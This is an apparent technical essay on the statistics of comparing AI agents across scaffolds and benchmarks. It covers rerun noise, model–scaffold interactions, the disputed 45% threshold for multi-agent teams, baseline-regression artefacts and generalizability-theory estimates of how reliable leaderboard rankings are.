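*The Double Measurement Confound* notes that few-shot prompting "triples" the gap between Sonnet and Haiku, from one task to three. The interaction is therefore 2 tasks out of 15, or 13 points. For independent cells with these scores, the standard error is 24 points. Pairing might reduce it to about 13, but even in that best case the interaction is only one standard error from zero. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, who ran the experiment, repeated one cell (Sonnet with tool-calling), 2 of its 15 outcomes changed, also 13%.

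You can also test for an interaction without assuming how much noise there is. If there were no interaction, each task's difference of differences would be as likely to be positive as negative. The 15 values must add up to 2. The strongest evidence for an interaction would be two tasks at +1 and the rest at zero, but two signs agree by chance half the time, which gives a p-value of 0.5. Every other arrangement gives a higher p-value, so the tripling can't have a p-value below 0.5 on this test.

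When Sonnet was run again with tool-calling, the only two outcomes that changed went from failure to success, so it solved 13 tasks instead of 11. If the table had used that run, Sonnet's lead under tool-calling would also have been three tasks, and the interaction would have been zero.

Few-shot may still affect Sonnet and Haiku differently. An interaction of 13 points would matter a lot to anyone choosing between them, but this experiment had little chance of detecting one. Detecting it would take roughly 115 tasks in the best case, with one run per cell, and the whole retail set is only about that size. Few-shot results are also hard to interpret because the leaderboard team found real test tasks among the scaffold's worked examples for tau-bench's airline tasks.

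In the grid's most consistent pattern, react came last with all three models. The largest drop for any one model was GPT-4o's, from 10 tasks to 6, but even that had a p-value of 0.29. Zhang and colleagues present the grid as an estimate and don't claim significance for any of these differences.

### Comparing a change of scaffold with a rerun

Liu and Han's study is larger, and its main strength is that it directly measures variation between reruns. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified. All seven attempted the 45 tasks that annotators estimated would take a person more than an hour, and four also attempted the 447 other usable tasks, of which 445 could be scored. They reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five in all three.

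For any two runs, they counted the tasks that passed in one and failed in the other. They also scored the overlap between the source files the agent edited in each run, with 1 meaning exactly the same files.

| What changed between the runs | Hard tasks with a different outcome (median) | Similarity of edited files |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (a rerun) | 13% | 0.80 |
| The scaffold | 13% | 0.79 |
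| The model | 26% | 0.74 |

Changing the scaffold altered about as many outcomes as running the same scaffold again. If each scaffold reliably solved certain tasks that the others failed, those differences should recur in a second run. Two models' results included 12 cases where, in each of two runs, exactly one scaffold in a pair solved the task. It was the same scaffold both times in 5 of these cases and a different one in the other 7.

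Switching scaffolds can change the score even if it changes no more task outcomes than rerunning the same scaffold does. If, out of n tasks, b pass only in the first scaffold and c pass only in the second, the share of changed outcomes is (b + c)/n, while the difference in score is (b − c)/n. Changes from a rerun tend to cancel out, but changes from a new scaffold could mostly go in one direction.

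This happened with Qwen3.8-27B, a model with public weights. On the larger task set it scored 70.1% in OpenCode, 78.2% in Claude Code and 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent. The likely explanation is that the model sometimes wrote a response longer than the scaffold's limit, and Claude Code then asked it to continue while OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended this way and 33 of them failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146, but the p-value was 0.076, so the result is not conclusive. A model that never exceeded the limit would not be affected by this difference between the scaffolds.

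DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 1.8 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on those tasks, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 9.2 points lower, so the interaction between these two models and two scaffolds is 11 points. Cochran's Q across the four models gives a p-value below 0.001 for this pair of scaffolds, which is good evidence that the effect of choosing OpenCode over mini-SWE-agent depends on the model. For Claude Code against mini-SWE-agent, the p-value is 0.06, which is inconclusive.

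Changing the scaffold may resemble a rerun only among mature, general-purpose coding scaffolds. GPT-5.4's scores with CORE-Agent and Codex CLI differ by 44 points, far more than a rerun could produce.

### Showing that an effect is small

A non-significant result can come from having too little data, though it is often reported as "no difference". On the 45 hard tasks, two runs typically disagree on about six, and only those tasks help show which scaffold is better. If the runs disagreed on five tasks and all five favoured the same scaffold, the p-value would be 0.0625, still above the significance threshold. Liu and Han calculate that their test would miss a true 13-point difference about half the time.

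An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by assuming that the difference is at least as large as some margin. The data rule out that assumption if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. The level is 90% because the procedure combines two tests at 5% each, one against a large positive difference and one against a large negative one.

Liu and Han's results on the larger task set include every combination of outcomes for a margin of 5 points:

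| Model | Difference in score | 90% interval | Excludes zero? | Within 5 points? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Code − OpenCode: −0.2 | −1.8 to +1.4 | No | Yes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code − mini-SWE-agent: +2.0 | +0.4 to +3.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Claude Code − OpenCode: +2.9 | −0.3 to +6.1 | No | No |
| Qwen3.8-27B | mini-SWE-agent − OpenCode: +9.2 | +6.1 to +12.3 | Yes | No |

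The result for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is the most likely to mislead. The difference between the scaffolds isn't statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a 6-point advantage for Claude Code, so they don't show that the scaffolds are equal. With Claude Opus 5.5, there is some evidence of a difference and good evidence that it is small.

The experimenter should set the margin in advance, based on the size of difference that would affect a decision. Liu and Han started with 10 points and tightened it to 5 after the larger set had run, because 5 was about the smallest difference that set could reliably detect. Tightening the margin made equivalence harder to show, so it is hard to accuse them of choosing a convenient one. But a margin based on what a dataset can detect may not match the size of difference a user would care about.

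Averaging over models doesn't settle whether there is an interaction either. Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average across the four models, with an interval within 2 points, but opposite effects may have cancelled out. To show that an additive model is good enough, the interval for the interaction itself has to fit inside the margin. With 500 tasks, one run and independent cells, a 90% interval extends 6.7 points on each side of the estimate, so it could never fit within 5 points, even if the estimate were exactly zero. Pairing and repeats are what make such a claim possible. (Whether points are the right scale for it is a separate matter, which also affects formal interaction tests on SWE-bench.)

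### When the grid has missing cells

Large comparisons are rarely fully crossed. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* covers nine benchmarks and nine scaffolds, not counting the few-shot scaffold that its team excluded. Its published grid contains 12 of the 81 possible pairings. Many of the missing pairings would make no sense, such as a web-browsing scaffold on competitive programming, but the gaps leave only three benchmarks with two usable scaffolds: CORE-Bench Hard, Online Mind2Web and a small version of SWE-bench Verified. On the other six, readers can compare models but can't tell how a change of scaffold would affect them.

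Some models are also missing from some benchmarks. The team didn't run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, where the agent carries out tasks on websites, because they estimated that it would cost about $20,000. They ran Claude Sonnet 4 instead. Opus 4.1's average therefore covers a different set of benchmarks from GPT-5's.

We can draw each model and each scaffold as a point, with a line joining every pair that someone has run together. If model A ran only in the old scaffold and model B only in the new one, the two lines don't connect, and no analysis can separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. If A also ran in the new scaffold, the three lines form a chain, and the additive model can predict the result for B in the old scaffold from the other three results, as long as there is no interaction.

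The smallest experiment that can test that assumption is to run two models in each of two scaffolds. In Arjmandi's main comparisons, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in Anthropic's scaffold and a neutral one called deepagents, while GPT-5.5 ran in OpenAI's scaffold and deepagents. The models can be compared in deepagents, but these results can't show whether Anthropic's scaffold would help GPT-5.5 as much as it helps Opus.

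The leaderboard has a similar gap on CORE-Bench Hard. Its page on *CORE-Agent* lists 24 models (counting different reasoning settings separately), while its page on *Claude Code* lists four, all made by Anthropic. Those four ran in both scaffolds, so one could try to use their results to predict how GPT-5 would do in Claude Code. The prediction depends heavily on which Claude model is used. Opus 4.1 scored 42.2% in Claude Code, 9 points less than in CORE-Agent, which implies that GPT-5 would also do worse in Claude Code. But for Opus 4.5, the leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page reports that a scaffold using Claude Code "drastically outperforms" CORE-Agent, which implies that GPT-5 would do much better.

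More links would help, especially from models outside Anthropic. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which estimates how reliable the leaderboard's rankings are, also describes CORE-Agent as less connected than the general-purpose scaffold, which ran on three benchmarks. But extra links can't correct for cells that are missing for a reason related to the result. If developers mostly publish native scaffolds with their own models, the observed cells will tend to be well-matched pairs.

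### Scaffolds tuned on one model

Even a complete grid can be unfair if someone developed a scaffold by testing it on one of the models. Suppose a team tests ten prompts with model A and keeps the best. Part of that prompt's advantage may carry over to other models, but part may be specific to A. Model B then gets a scaffold that fits it less well, and the grid shows an interaction that might have gone the other way if the team had chosen the prompt using B. The interaction is real for that scaffold, but it is poor evidence that A is better at using scaffolds of that kind.

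Reporting the best score from several prompts also inflates A's result by chance. Suppose all ten prompts are equally good and the team tests each once on 50 tasks. At the 13% rerun rate used above, run-to-run noise gives each score a standard deviation of 3.6 points, so the best of the ten scores will be about 5.5 points too high on average. If the team reports that score for A and then runs B only once, A gains an average advantage of about 5.5 points that comes from neither the model nor the scaffold.

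A fresh run on new tasks removes the part due to luck. To deal with the rest, the team can tune the scaffold separately for each model, with the same number of attempts, on tasks outside the test. This allows a fair comparison of the models, each with its best scaffold. To compare models on a shared scaffold, the team can tune it on all the models together or on none of them, and freeze it before the test. If the team can do neither, it should at least name the model it used during development.

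The effort spent connecting each scaffold to the benchmark also needs to be equal. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which the same scaffold and model scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one. They also cite a study in which models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points when moved to another scaffold, while the original models varied far less.

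## When a scaffold helps weak models and hurts strong ones

A scaffold's effect can depend on the model inside it even if nobody tuned the scaffold for any particular model. Suppose a team adds a step in which a second copy of the model reviews each answer and may change it. The review will correct some wrong answers and spoil some right ones. The stronger the model, the fewer wrong answers there are to correct and the more right ones there are to spoil, so the same review could help a weak model and hurt a strong one.

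### Rescues and breaks

Let p be the share of tasks that a model solves in the old scaffold, r the share of its failures that the new scaffold rescues, and h the share of its successes that the new scaffold breaks. Then

gain from the new scaffold = (1 − p)r − ph

Here is the result for three models when r is 0.18 and h is 0.22:

| Score in old scaffold | Points rescued | Points broken | Score in new scaffold | Gain |
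| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 14.4 | 4.4 | 30% | +10 |
| 45% | 9.9 | 9.9 | 45% | 0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 17.6 | 66% | −14 |

The gain is zero at p = r/(r + h), which here is 0.18/0.40, or 45%. Above that, the gain is negative. This threshold depends only on the ratio of r to h. If r were 0.09 and h were 0.11, it would still be 45%, but every gain and loss would be half as large.

In this crossover, the better scaffold depends on the model, but the stronger model scores higher with either scaffold. The new scaffold raises the 20% model's score by 10 points and lowers the 80% model's by 14, so the interaction is −14 − 10 = −24 points, and the strong model's lead shrinks from 60 points to 36. In general, the new scaffold multiplies the gap between two models by 1 − r − h, so the stronger model stays ahead as long as r + h is less than 1.

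*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) derives the same formula for agents that exchange answers over several rounds. If r and h stay the same in every round, all scores move towards the threshold. The 80% model would fall to 66%, 58% and then 53%, and the 20% model would rise to 30%, 36% and then 40%.

For any one model, the formula is true by definition, whatever the values of r and h. The prediction that weak models gain and strong ones lose also assumes that r and h are about the same for every model. That may well be false, because a strong model might be less likely to abandon a correct answer. If the review broke only 2% of the 80% model's successes, that model would gain 2 points, and its own threshold would be 90%.

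Measuring r and h is also hard because rerunning the same scaffold rescues and breaks tasks too. In Liu and Han's reruns, 13% of outcomes changed. If half of those changes went each way, a rerun of a model that solves 45% of tasks would "rescue" 12% of its failures and "break" 14% of its successes, which gives a threshold of 45%. For a model that solves 80%, the same calculation gives a threshold of 80%. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that fresh, independent attempts always give a threshold equal to the model's average score. Estimates of r and h therefore mean little without a rerun for comparison.

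### Why a scaffold rescues or breaks tasks

A scaffold has little room to improve a strong model's results, which can explain a small gain but not a loss. A scaffold hurts a strong model only if it makes the model fail tasks it would have solved alone.

A scaffold can hurt a strong model by imposing a fixed workflow when the model already has a better strategy. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PlanCraft, a benchmark in which agents craft items in the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A team of agents divided the job into researching the recipe, checking the inventory and crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The agents' messages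 to each other also used tokens that could have gone towards the task.

Dividing up work can also rescue tasks. On questions for a financial analyst, the single agent searched sources one at a time and didn't cover enough of them. A team could give regulatory news to one agent, company filings to another and the effects on operations to a third, then combine the findings. Kim and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the averages and didn't measure r or h directly.

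Coordination leaves fewer tokens for thinking, even when the division of labour is sensible. Suppose three agents each make two calls under a shared limit of 12,000 tokens, and repeated instructions and messages take up 3,000 of them. That leaves 1,500 tokens per call for thinking. A single agent with 500 tokens of instructions would have 11,500 for one continuous line of thought. The agents in a team also have to compress what they know into messages, and may leave out details that other agents need.

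A scaffold can also hurt a weak model and help a stronger one, if the weak model can't operate it. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi describes results in which a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored between 5% and 25% on six benchmarks when run in AgentVerse, a framework for teams of agents. The same model scored between 40% and 86% when simply prompted to reason step by step. Differences that large seem more likely to come from the model repeatedly breaking the pipeline than from bad advice from the other agents. In the formula, such a model has a low r and a high h. A scaffold could therefore hurt the weakest models, help those in the middle, and hurt the strongest.

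### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues ran the largest test of whether stronger models gain less. It is about teams of agents, where the scaffold decides how many copies of a model work on a task and how they communicate. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- independent: the agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without checking them
- centralized: an orchestrator hands out the work and combines the results
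- decentralized: the agents debate until they reach a consensus
- hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also message each other

Nine models ran on four benchmarks and eight ran on two more, each in all five arrangements, for a total of 260 configurations. Prompts and tools were the same throughout.

Kim and colleagues also report matching the budgets, but the match was loose. Their appendix allows a single agent up to 10 iterations and a centralized team up to 45 (five rounds, with three agents taking three iterations each per round). In practice, single agents averaged 7 turns and centralized teams 28. Extra turns should help the teams, so they might explain some of the teams' gains but not their losses.

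The benchmarks are in order of the single agent's average score:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Difference in points | Relative change, worst to best team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | +2.9 | −35% to +9.2% |
| Terminal-Bench | 34.4% | 35.0% | +0.6 | −19.2% to +1.7% |
| Finance Agent | 34.9% | 63.1% | +28.2 | +57% to +80.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 51.1% | −1.1 | −14.9% to −2.1% |
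| PlanCraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −22.2 | −70.0% to −39.1% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | +3.5 | −11% to +5.6% |

The widely quoted range from +80.8% to −70.0% is in relative terms. In absolute terms, centralized teams gained 28 points on Finance Agent and independent teams lost 40 points on PlanCraft.

Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The results in the table fit this only roughly. Single agents scored almost the same on Finance Agent and Terminal-Bench, but the best team beat them by 28 points on one and by less than a point on the other. Decentralized teams also slightly outperformed single agents on WorkBench, the benchmark where single agents scored highest. How easily a task splits into parts seems to matter at least as much as a single agent's success rate.

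The figure of 45% comes from a regression that predicts each configuration's score from 19 quantities. One of these is the single-agent score multiplied by the logarithm of one plus the number of agents. Its coefficient is −0.236, so extra agents add less when the single-agent score is higher. The coefficient for the number of agents alone is +0.040. The two effects cancel when the single-agent score is 0.040/0.236 = 0.17 standard deviations above its average, or about 45%. But the 95% interval for the +0.040 coefficient runs from −0.074 to +0.155, so the threshold is much less certain than the figure of 45% suggests.

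The evidence for the −0.236 is also weaker than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. Results from the same benchmark resemble each other, and there are only six benchmarks. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.105. A separate correction for testing 19 coefficients gives 0.084. Kim and colleagues nonetheless call the threshold their most robust finding, with a p-value of 0.004 after the first correction. That p-value belongs to a different coefficient, the main effect of the single-agent score, which is positive. Unsurprisingly, models that do well alone also tend to do well in teams, but this doesn't imply that teams help them less.

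The full regression explains about 37% of the variation in configurations not used to fit it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version with only the model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360. Adding the single-agent score to an intermediate version lowered R² from 0.363 to 0.358.

Kim and colleagues also report that the regression picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. It did worse on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. It wrongly predicted that hybrid teams would be best for all three.

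The 45% rule has more direct support from SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether the best team would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 cases. This test compares one single-agent score with the highest of four team scores, so luck favours the teams. If the single agent is always compared with the centralized team instead, the rule is correct in 12 of 16 cases, based on the published scores. It is correct in all eight cases on SWE-bench Verified but only four of eight on Terminal-Bench, where two of the misses are ties.

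The table compares these scores for strong and weak models on the same tasks. It gives the percentage solved by a single agent and then by a centralized team, and includes a ninth model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Change | Terminal-Bench | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 5 → 35 | +30 | 25 → 20 | −5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15 → 25 | +10 | 15 → 15 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40 → 50 | +10 | 30 → 15 | −15 |
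| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 → 35 | −15 | 20 → 25 | +5 |
| GPT-5 | 65 → 60 | −5 | 30 → 45 | +15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 → 55 | −15 | 45 → 10 | −35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70 → 50 | −20 | 25 → 25 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 → 70 | −5 | 60 → 45 | −15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80 → 75 | −5 | 60 → 50 | −10 |

On SWE-bench Verified, the three weakest models gained and the other six lost. But each score comes from only 20 tasks, and most have a 95% interval of about 20 points on either side. Noise that large can produce such a pattern by chance.

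### How a noisy baseline creates a false pattern

Suppose nine models all have a true success rate of 50%, whether they work alone or in a team, and a researcher tests each of them on 20 tasks. One model scores 65% alone by luck. Its expected score in a team is still 50%, so it will appear to lose about 15 points there. A model that scores 35% alone by bad luck will appear to gain about 15. The researcher would find that teams help weak models and hurt strong ones, although the models are equally strong and teams make no difference.

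The problem is that the baseline is on both sides of the comparison. Gain is the team score minus the baseline, so any luck in the baseline raises the baseline and lowers the gain by the same amount. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, give a formula for the size of the effect. Let β be the true slope, meaning the change in gain for each extra point of true baseline success. Let λ be the share of the variance in measured baselines that comes from real differences between models, with noise making up the rest. If the two tests have independent noise, the slope that a researcher should expect to measure is

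λβ − (1 − λ)

If the true gain is unrelated to the true baseline, β is zero and the expected slope is −(1 − λ). For example, if the models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, λ is 225/325 = 0.69. The gain will then appear to fall by about 3 points for every 10-point rise in the baseline.

The formula gives a rough check on the table of nine models. On SWE-bench Verified, the slope of the change against the single-agent score is −0.48. Noise from having only 20 tasks would produce a slope of about −0.13, because the single-agent scores range from 5% to 80% and most of that variation reflects real differences between models. On Terminal-Bench the slope is almost the same, −0.47, but the models' scores are closer together, so noise alone could produce about −0.38. Both estimates of the noise's effect are probably too high, because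 the single agents and the teams attempted the same 20 tasks and some of the noise is common to both scores.

So the artefact could account for most of the pattern on Terminal-Bench but not on SWE-bench Verified. But the SWE-bench result depends heavily on GPT-5 nano. Without that model, the slope is −0.34, of which noise could account for about −0.22.

The artefact probably also affects the coefficient of −0.236, although Kim and colleagues' regression predicts scores rather than gains. A single agent's score is the baseline itself, including its run-to-run luck, whereas a team's score comes from separate runs with their own luck. The baseline will therefore predict single-agent scores better than team scores, and this difference can appear in the regression as a declining benefit from extra agents.

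The simplest remedy is to measure capability with data that are not used to compute the gain. A researcher with several runs of the single agent can use some to rank the models and the others to compute the gains. This removes the effect of run-to-run luck, but not the effect of which tasks happened to be in the test. Another option is to rank the models by their scores on different tasks. Yang and Shi simulated experiments in which capability had no effect on the gain, each with 18 model-domain pairs. Regressing the gain on the baseline score used to compute it produced a significant decline in 20% of the simulations. Ranking models by their scores in other domains reduced this to 7%.

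Kim and colleagues have a measure of capability from outside their experiment, an index that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. Their regression includes a term that multiplies this index by the efficiency of each arrangement, which is highest for the single agent and much lower for the teams. If stronger models lost more from working in teams, the coefficient on this term should be positive. It is −0.011, with a 95% interval from −0.060 to +0.038. Efficiency is an imperfect stand-in for the difference between single agents and teams, but this result does not support the idea that more capable models lose more.

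### Does the threshold appear elsewhere?

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested the 45% threshold on 235 comparisons from four studies, including the centralized teams in the table above, and found that it separated average gains from average losses in only one study. In that study, by Kim and colleagues, teams gained an average of 5.6 points when the single agent scored below 45% and lost 13.9 points otherwise. Tran and Kiela, who gave single agents and teams equal numbers of thinking tokens, found average losses of 0.4 points below 45% and 1.4 points above it. Jwalapuram and colleagues found losses of 0.3 and 1.1 points. Choi and colleagues found gains of 11.2 and 3.4 points, though only two of their comparisons were below 45%.

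The change was therefore more negative above 45% than below it in all four studies, but a baseline artefact or the limited room for improvement near 100% would also produce that pattern. Only Kim and colleagues' data show a switch from gain to loss.

A regression on the same 235 comparisons also found no bend at 45%. The slopes above and below that point differed by 0.03, with a standard error of 0.17. The artefact of having the baseline on both sides largely cancels when one slope is subtracted from the other. But this isn't a good test of the rescue-and-break formula, which predicts a straight line that passes through zero at the threshold without bending. On the log-odds scale used in the regression, that line would curve, but it still wouldn't change suddenly at 45%. The missing bend is therefore evidence against a sharp limit on the usefulness of teams, but it is little evidence for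 or against a gradual decline.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also objects that the gains at low baselines may come from producing several answers, since a single agent can do that too and take a vote. In the study by Choi and colleagues, a single run scored 67.0% on average. A simple vote among five agents' first answers scored 74.7%, and after two rounds of debate the five agents scored 71.5%. The gain over a single run therefore came from the extra answers, and the debate reduced it by about 3 points.

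The token budget can also affect whether a scaffold helps. In Tran and Kiela's tests, teams of agents beat single agents by 7.7 points when each system had only 100 thinking tokens, which cut off the reasoning of both. The teams trailed by 1.2 points with 500 tokens and by 2 to 4 points with 1,000 or more. A researcher who had tested only the 100-token budget might have concluded that the models were weak enough to need help.

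### A test with simulated customers

In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45% rule in a setting Kim and colleagues had not covered, where the agent has to talk to a customer. They used 50 tasks from each of the airline, retail and telecom domains of τ²-bench, the successor to tau-bench. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer could also change settings on the device that needed fixing.

The single agent was the benchmark's standard one. The team had an orchestrator that planned and spoke to the customer, a database agent that alone could call tools, and an adviser on company policy. In each conversation, the team could write up to four times the single agent's 75th-percentile token count.

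Each system attempted every task three times. The table shows the percentage scores of the single agent and then the team for the four models from OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 nano | 42.7 → 45.3 | 68.0 → 44.7 | 32.7 → 19.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 74.7 → 58.0 | 76.0 → 48.0 | 77.3 → 66.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 78.7 → 62.7 | 77.3 → 41.3 | 34.0 → 12.0 |
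| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.7 → 55.3 | 80.0 → 25.3 | 91.3 → 10.7 |

The team was clearly worse in 11 of these 12 cases. In the other case, GPT-5 nano on airline tasks, the difference was small enough to be noise. The 45% rule predicted gains for GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, but the team lost 13 and 22 points.

Taken at face value, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's scores on telecom tasks also imply that the threshold for this scaffold is at most 15%. The threshold is highest if the team broke all of the single agent's successes and its 12% came entirely from rescues. In that case r is 12/66 = 0.18 and h is 1, which gives a threshold of 15%.

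There is still some sign that stronger models lost more. Comparing the two OpenAI models with each other and the two Google models with each other in each of the three domains gives six comparisons. The stronger model lost more in all of them except the OpenAI comparison on telecom tasks. Luck in the baselines can't have created this pattern, because it was known before the experiment which model in each pair was stronger. But six comparisons are few, and Yang and Shi's main regression is inconclusive. It measures capability by each model's single-agent scores in the other two domains and gives a slope of −0.41, with a 95% interval from −1.51 to +0.68, so the data are compatible with both a steep decline and no decline.

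The results are much clearer at typical levels of capability, where the team did about 28 points worse. The estimated effect was negative across the whole range of models, though the interval included zero for the weakest.

Much of the loss came from running out of tokens. Across the 13 pairings that passed Yang and Shi's technical checks, 34% of the team's conversations ran out, and those conversations accounted for about three-quarters of the average loss. Removing the token limit helped in one of the three cases where Yang and Shi tried it. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's team caught up with the single agent on telecom tasks but used 5.5 times as many tokens.

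The thirteenth pairing was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, on telecom tasks. It scored 94.7% alone, the second-highest single-agent score in the study, and 23.3% in the team. In 56% of its planning calls, it failed to write a plan in a format the scaffold could read. The model was strong at the task but too weak to operate the scaffold, so its drop in score is poor evidence that teamwork harms models because they do well on their own.

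The scaffold was also seriously flawed, because the orchestrator wrote orders for database changes without seeing the tool definitions. The database agent carried out only 25% of those orders exactly as written. In a small trial, letting the orchestrator see the definitions raised this to 72% (13 of 18 orders), but Yang and Shi didn't repeat the full experiment with the fix. A better-designed team might have fixed more failures and caused fewer new ones.

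The choice of simulated customer may also matter. When Yang and Shi reran three airline cases with the benchmark's default customer model, GPT-5 nano's single agent scored 37.3% and its team scored 10 points higher. This was the study's only clear gain for a team, and it fits the 45% rule. But the difference between the two simulators was within the noise, and the two Google models did about as badly in teams as before.

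The rule is also ambiguous, because a low single-agent score can mean that the model is weak or that the tasks are hard for it. A scaffold that helps in one situation may not help in the other. In the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved only 34% of telecom tasks alone, so the rule classifies it as a model that needs help, but it averaged 78% in the other two domains, about the same as GPT-5 mini. Someone who upgrades the model in an existing agent keeps the tasks the same, so a threshold estimated mostly from differences between benchmarks may not predict whether their scaffold will still be worth having.

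## When a change of scaffold reorders the models

A scaffold that helps weak models more than strong ones narrows the gap between them but usually leaves the strong ones ahead. Other changes of scaffold alter the models' order. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.4 by 19 tasks in the CORE-Agent scaffold but trailed it by one in OpenCode. Leaderboards usually show each model in only one or two scaffolds, so people who use them need to know how common such reversals are.

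### How well a ranking generalises

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book on measuring behaviour, is a statistical method for this kind of question. Suppose several examiners mark students' answers to several questions. A student's mark depends partly on the examiners and the questions, so different examiners or questions might have produced a different ranking. The theory provides a way to estimate how much of the spread in marks comes from the students, the examiners, the questions and the interactions between them. From those estimates, one can work out how well the ranking would hold up with new examiners or questions.

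In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues treat models as the students, scaffolds as the examiners and benchmark tasks as the questions. They start with the probability p that a model solves a task in a scaffold, and describe its log-odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p):

log-odds = constant + model + scaffold + task + model×scaffold + model×task + scaffold×task

Each term after the constant is a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's variance, written σ², is called the term's variance component.

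| Variance component | What a large value means |
| --- | --- |
| model | Some models are better across scaffolds and tasks |
| scaffold | Some scaffolds are better whichever model they run |
| task | Some tasks are harder for every agent |
| model×scaffold | Different models benefit from different scaffolds |
| model×task | Different models are good at different tasks |
| scaffold×task | Different scaffolds suit different tasks |

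A residual component covers both the luck of a single attempt and any effect specific to one combination of model, scaffold and task. Few combinations have repeated runs, so the data can't separate the two.

If every model runs in the same s scaffolds on the same t tasks, the reliability of the models' ranking is

σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×task)/t + σ²(model×scaffold)/s + σ²(residual)/(t × s)]

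The numerator is the variation between models that would persist with new tasks and new scaffolds. The denominator is that variation plus any variation that could change the models' order. Task difficulty and the general quality of the scaffolds don't appear in the fraction, because they raise or lower all the models' scores together.

As the number of tasks grows without limit, the two terms divided by t disappear. The reliability then approaches a ceiling:

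σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(model×scaffold)/s]

Suppose the two variances are equal. The ceiling on reliability is then 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 with one scaffold and 1/(1 + 1/4) = 0.8 with four. Under the bell-curve assumption, a benchmark with a reliability of 0.5 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order about 75% of the time, and a reliability of 0.8 raises that to about 85%. The right order is the order of their averages over all the scaffolds and tasks that someone might have used. If the only scaffold happens to suit one of the models, adding tasks just measures that advantage more precisely.

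Reliability also depends on which models are in the ranking. If the models' standard deviation halves while the interaction stays the same size, σ²(model) falls to a quarter of its value, and the four-scaffold ceiling drops from 0.8 to 0.5. A benchmark that reliably separates strong models from weak ones may therefore be much less reliable for choosing among the top few.

### Reliability on nine benchmarks

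Hardy and colleagues applied this method to 29,923 attempts on the nine benchmarks of the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*. The data cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds, more than the nine scaffolds in the leaderboard's published grid.

| What is estimated | Range across the nine benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Reliability of a ranking of whole systems (a model with its scaffold) | 0.935–0.994 |
| Reliability of a ranking of models | 0.148–0.841 |
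| Agreement between two scaffolds on the order of the models | 0.151–0.852 |
| Gain in model-ranking reliability from unlimited tasks | 0.10 at most |

Systems are much easier to rank than models because a good match between model and scaffold is part of what makes a system better, so it counts as signal. The only noise comes from the tasks, and that noise shrinks as tasks are added. A leaderboard can therefore measure precisely how well Opus 4.6 performs in CORE-Agent while being a poor guide to how well it performs in general.

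Online-Mind2Web has the least reliable model ranking. Expanding it from 300 tasks to an unlimited number would raise the reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, could exceed a reliability of 0.75 by adding tasks alone.

Agreement between scaffolds is the expected correlation between models' scores under two randomly chosen scaffolds on the same tasks. It is lowest on Online-Mind2Web, at 0.151, which implies that changing the scaffold would reverse the order of about 45% of model pairs. It is highest on CORE-Bench Hard, at 0.852, which still implies reversals in about 18% of pairs. The reversal between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on the updated benchmark is therefore compatible with high overall agreement.

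These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% interval for agreement is 0.004 to 0.577 on Online-Mind2Web and 0.631 to 0.947 on CORE-Bench Hard. With many tasks, agreement is close to σ²(model) divided by the sum of σ²(model) and σ²(model×scaffold), so the estimated agreement of 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web means the interaction variance is about 5.6 times the model variance. At that ratio, raising the ceiling to 0.75 would take 17 scaffolds. Using the ends of the interval instead, it would take as few as 3 or as many as about 750.

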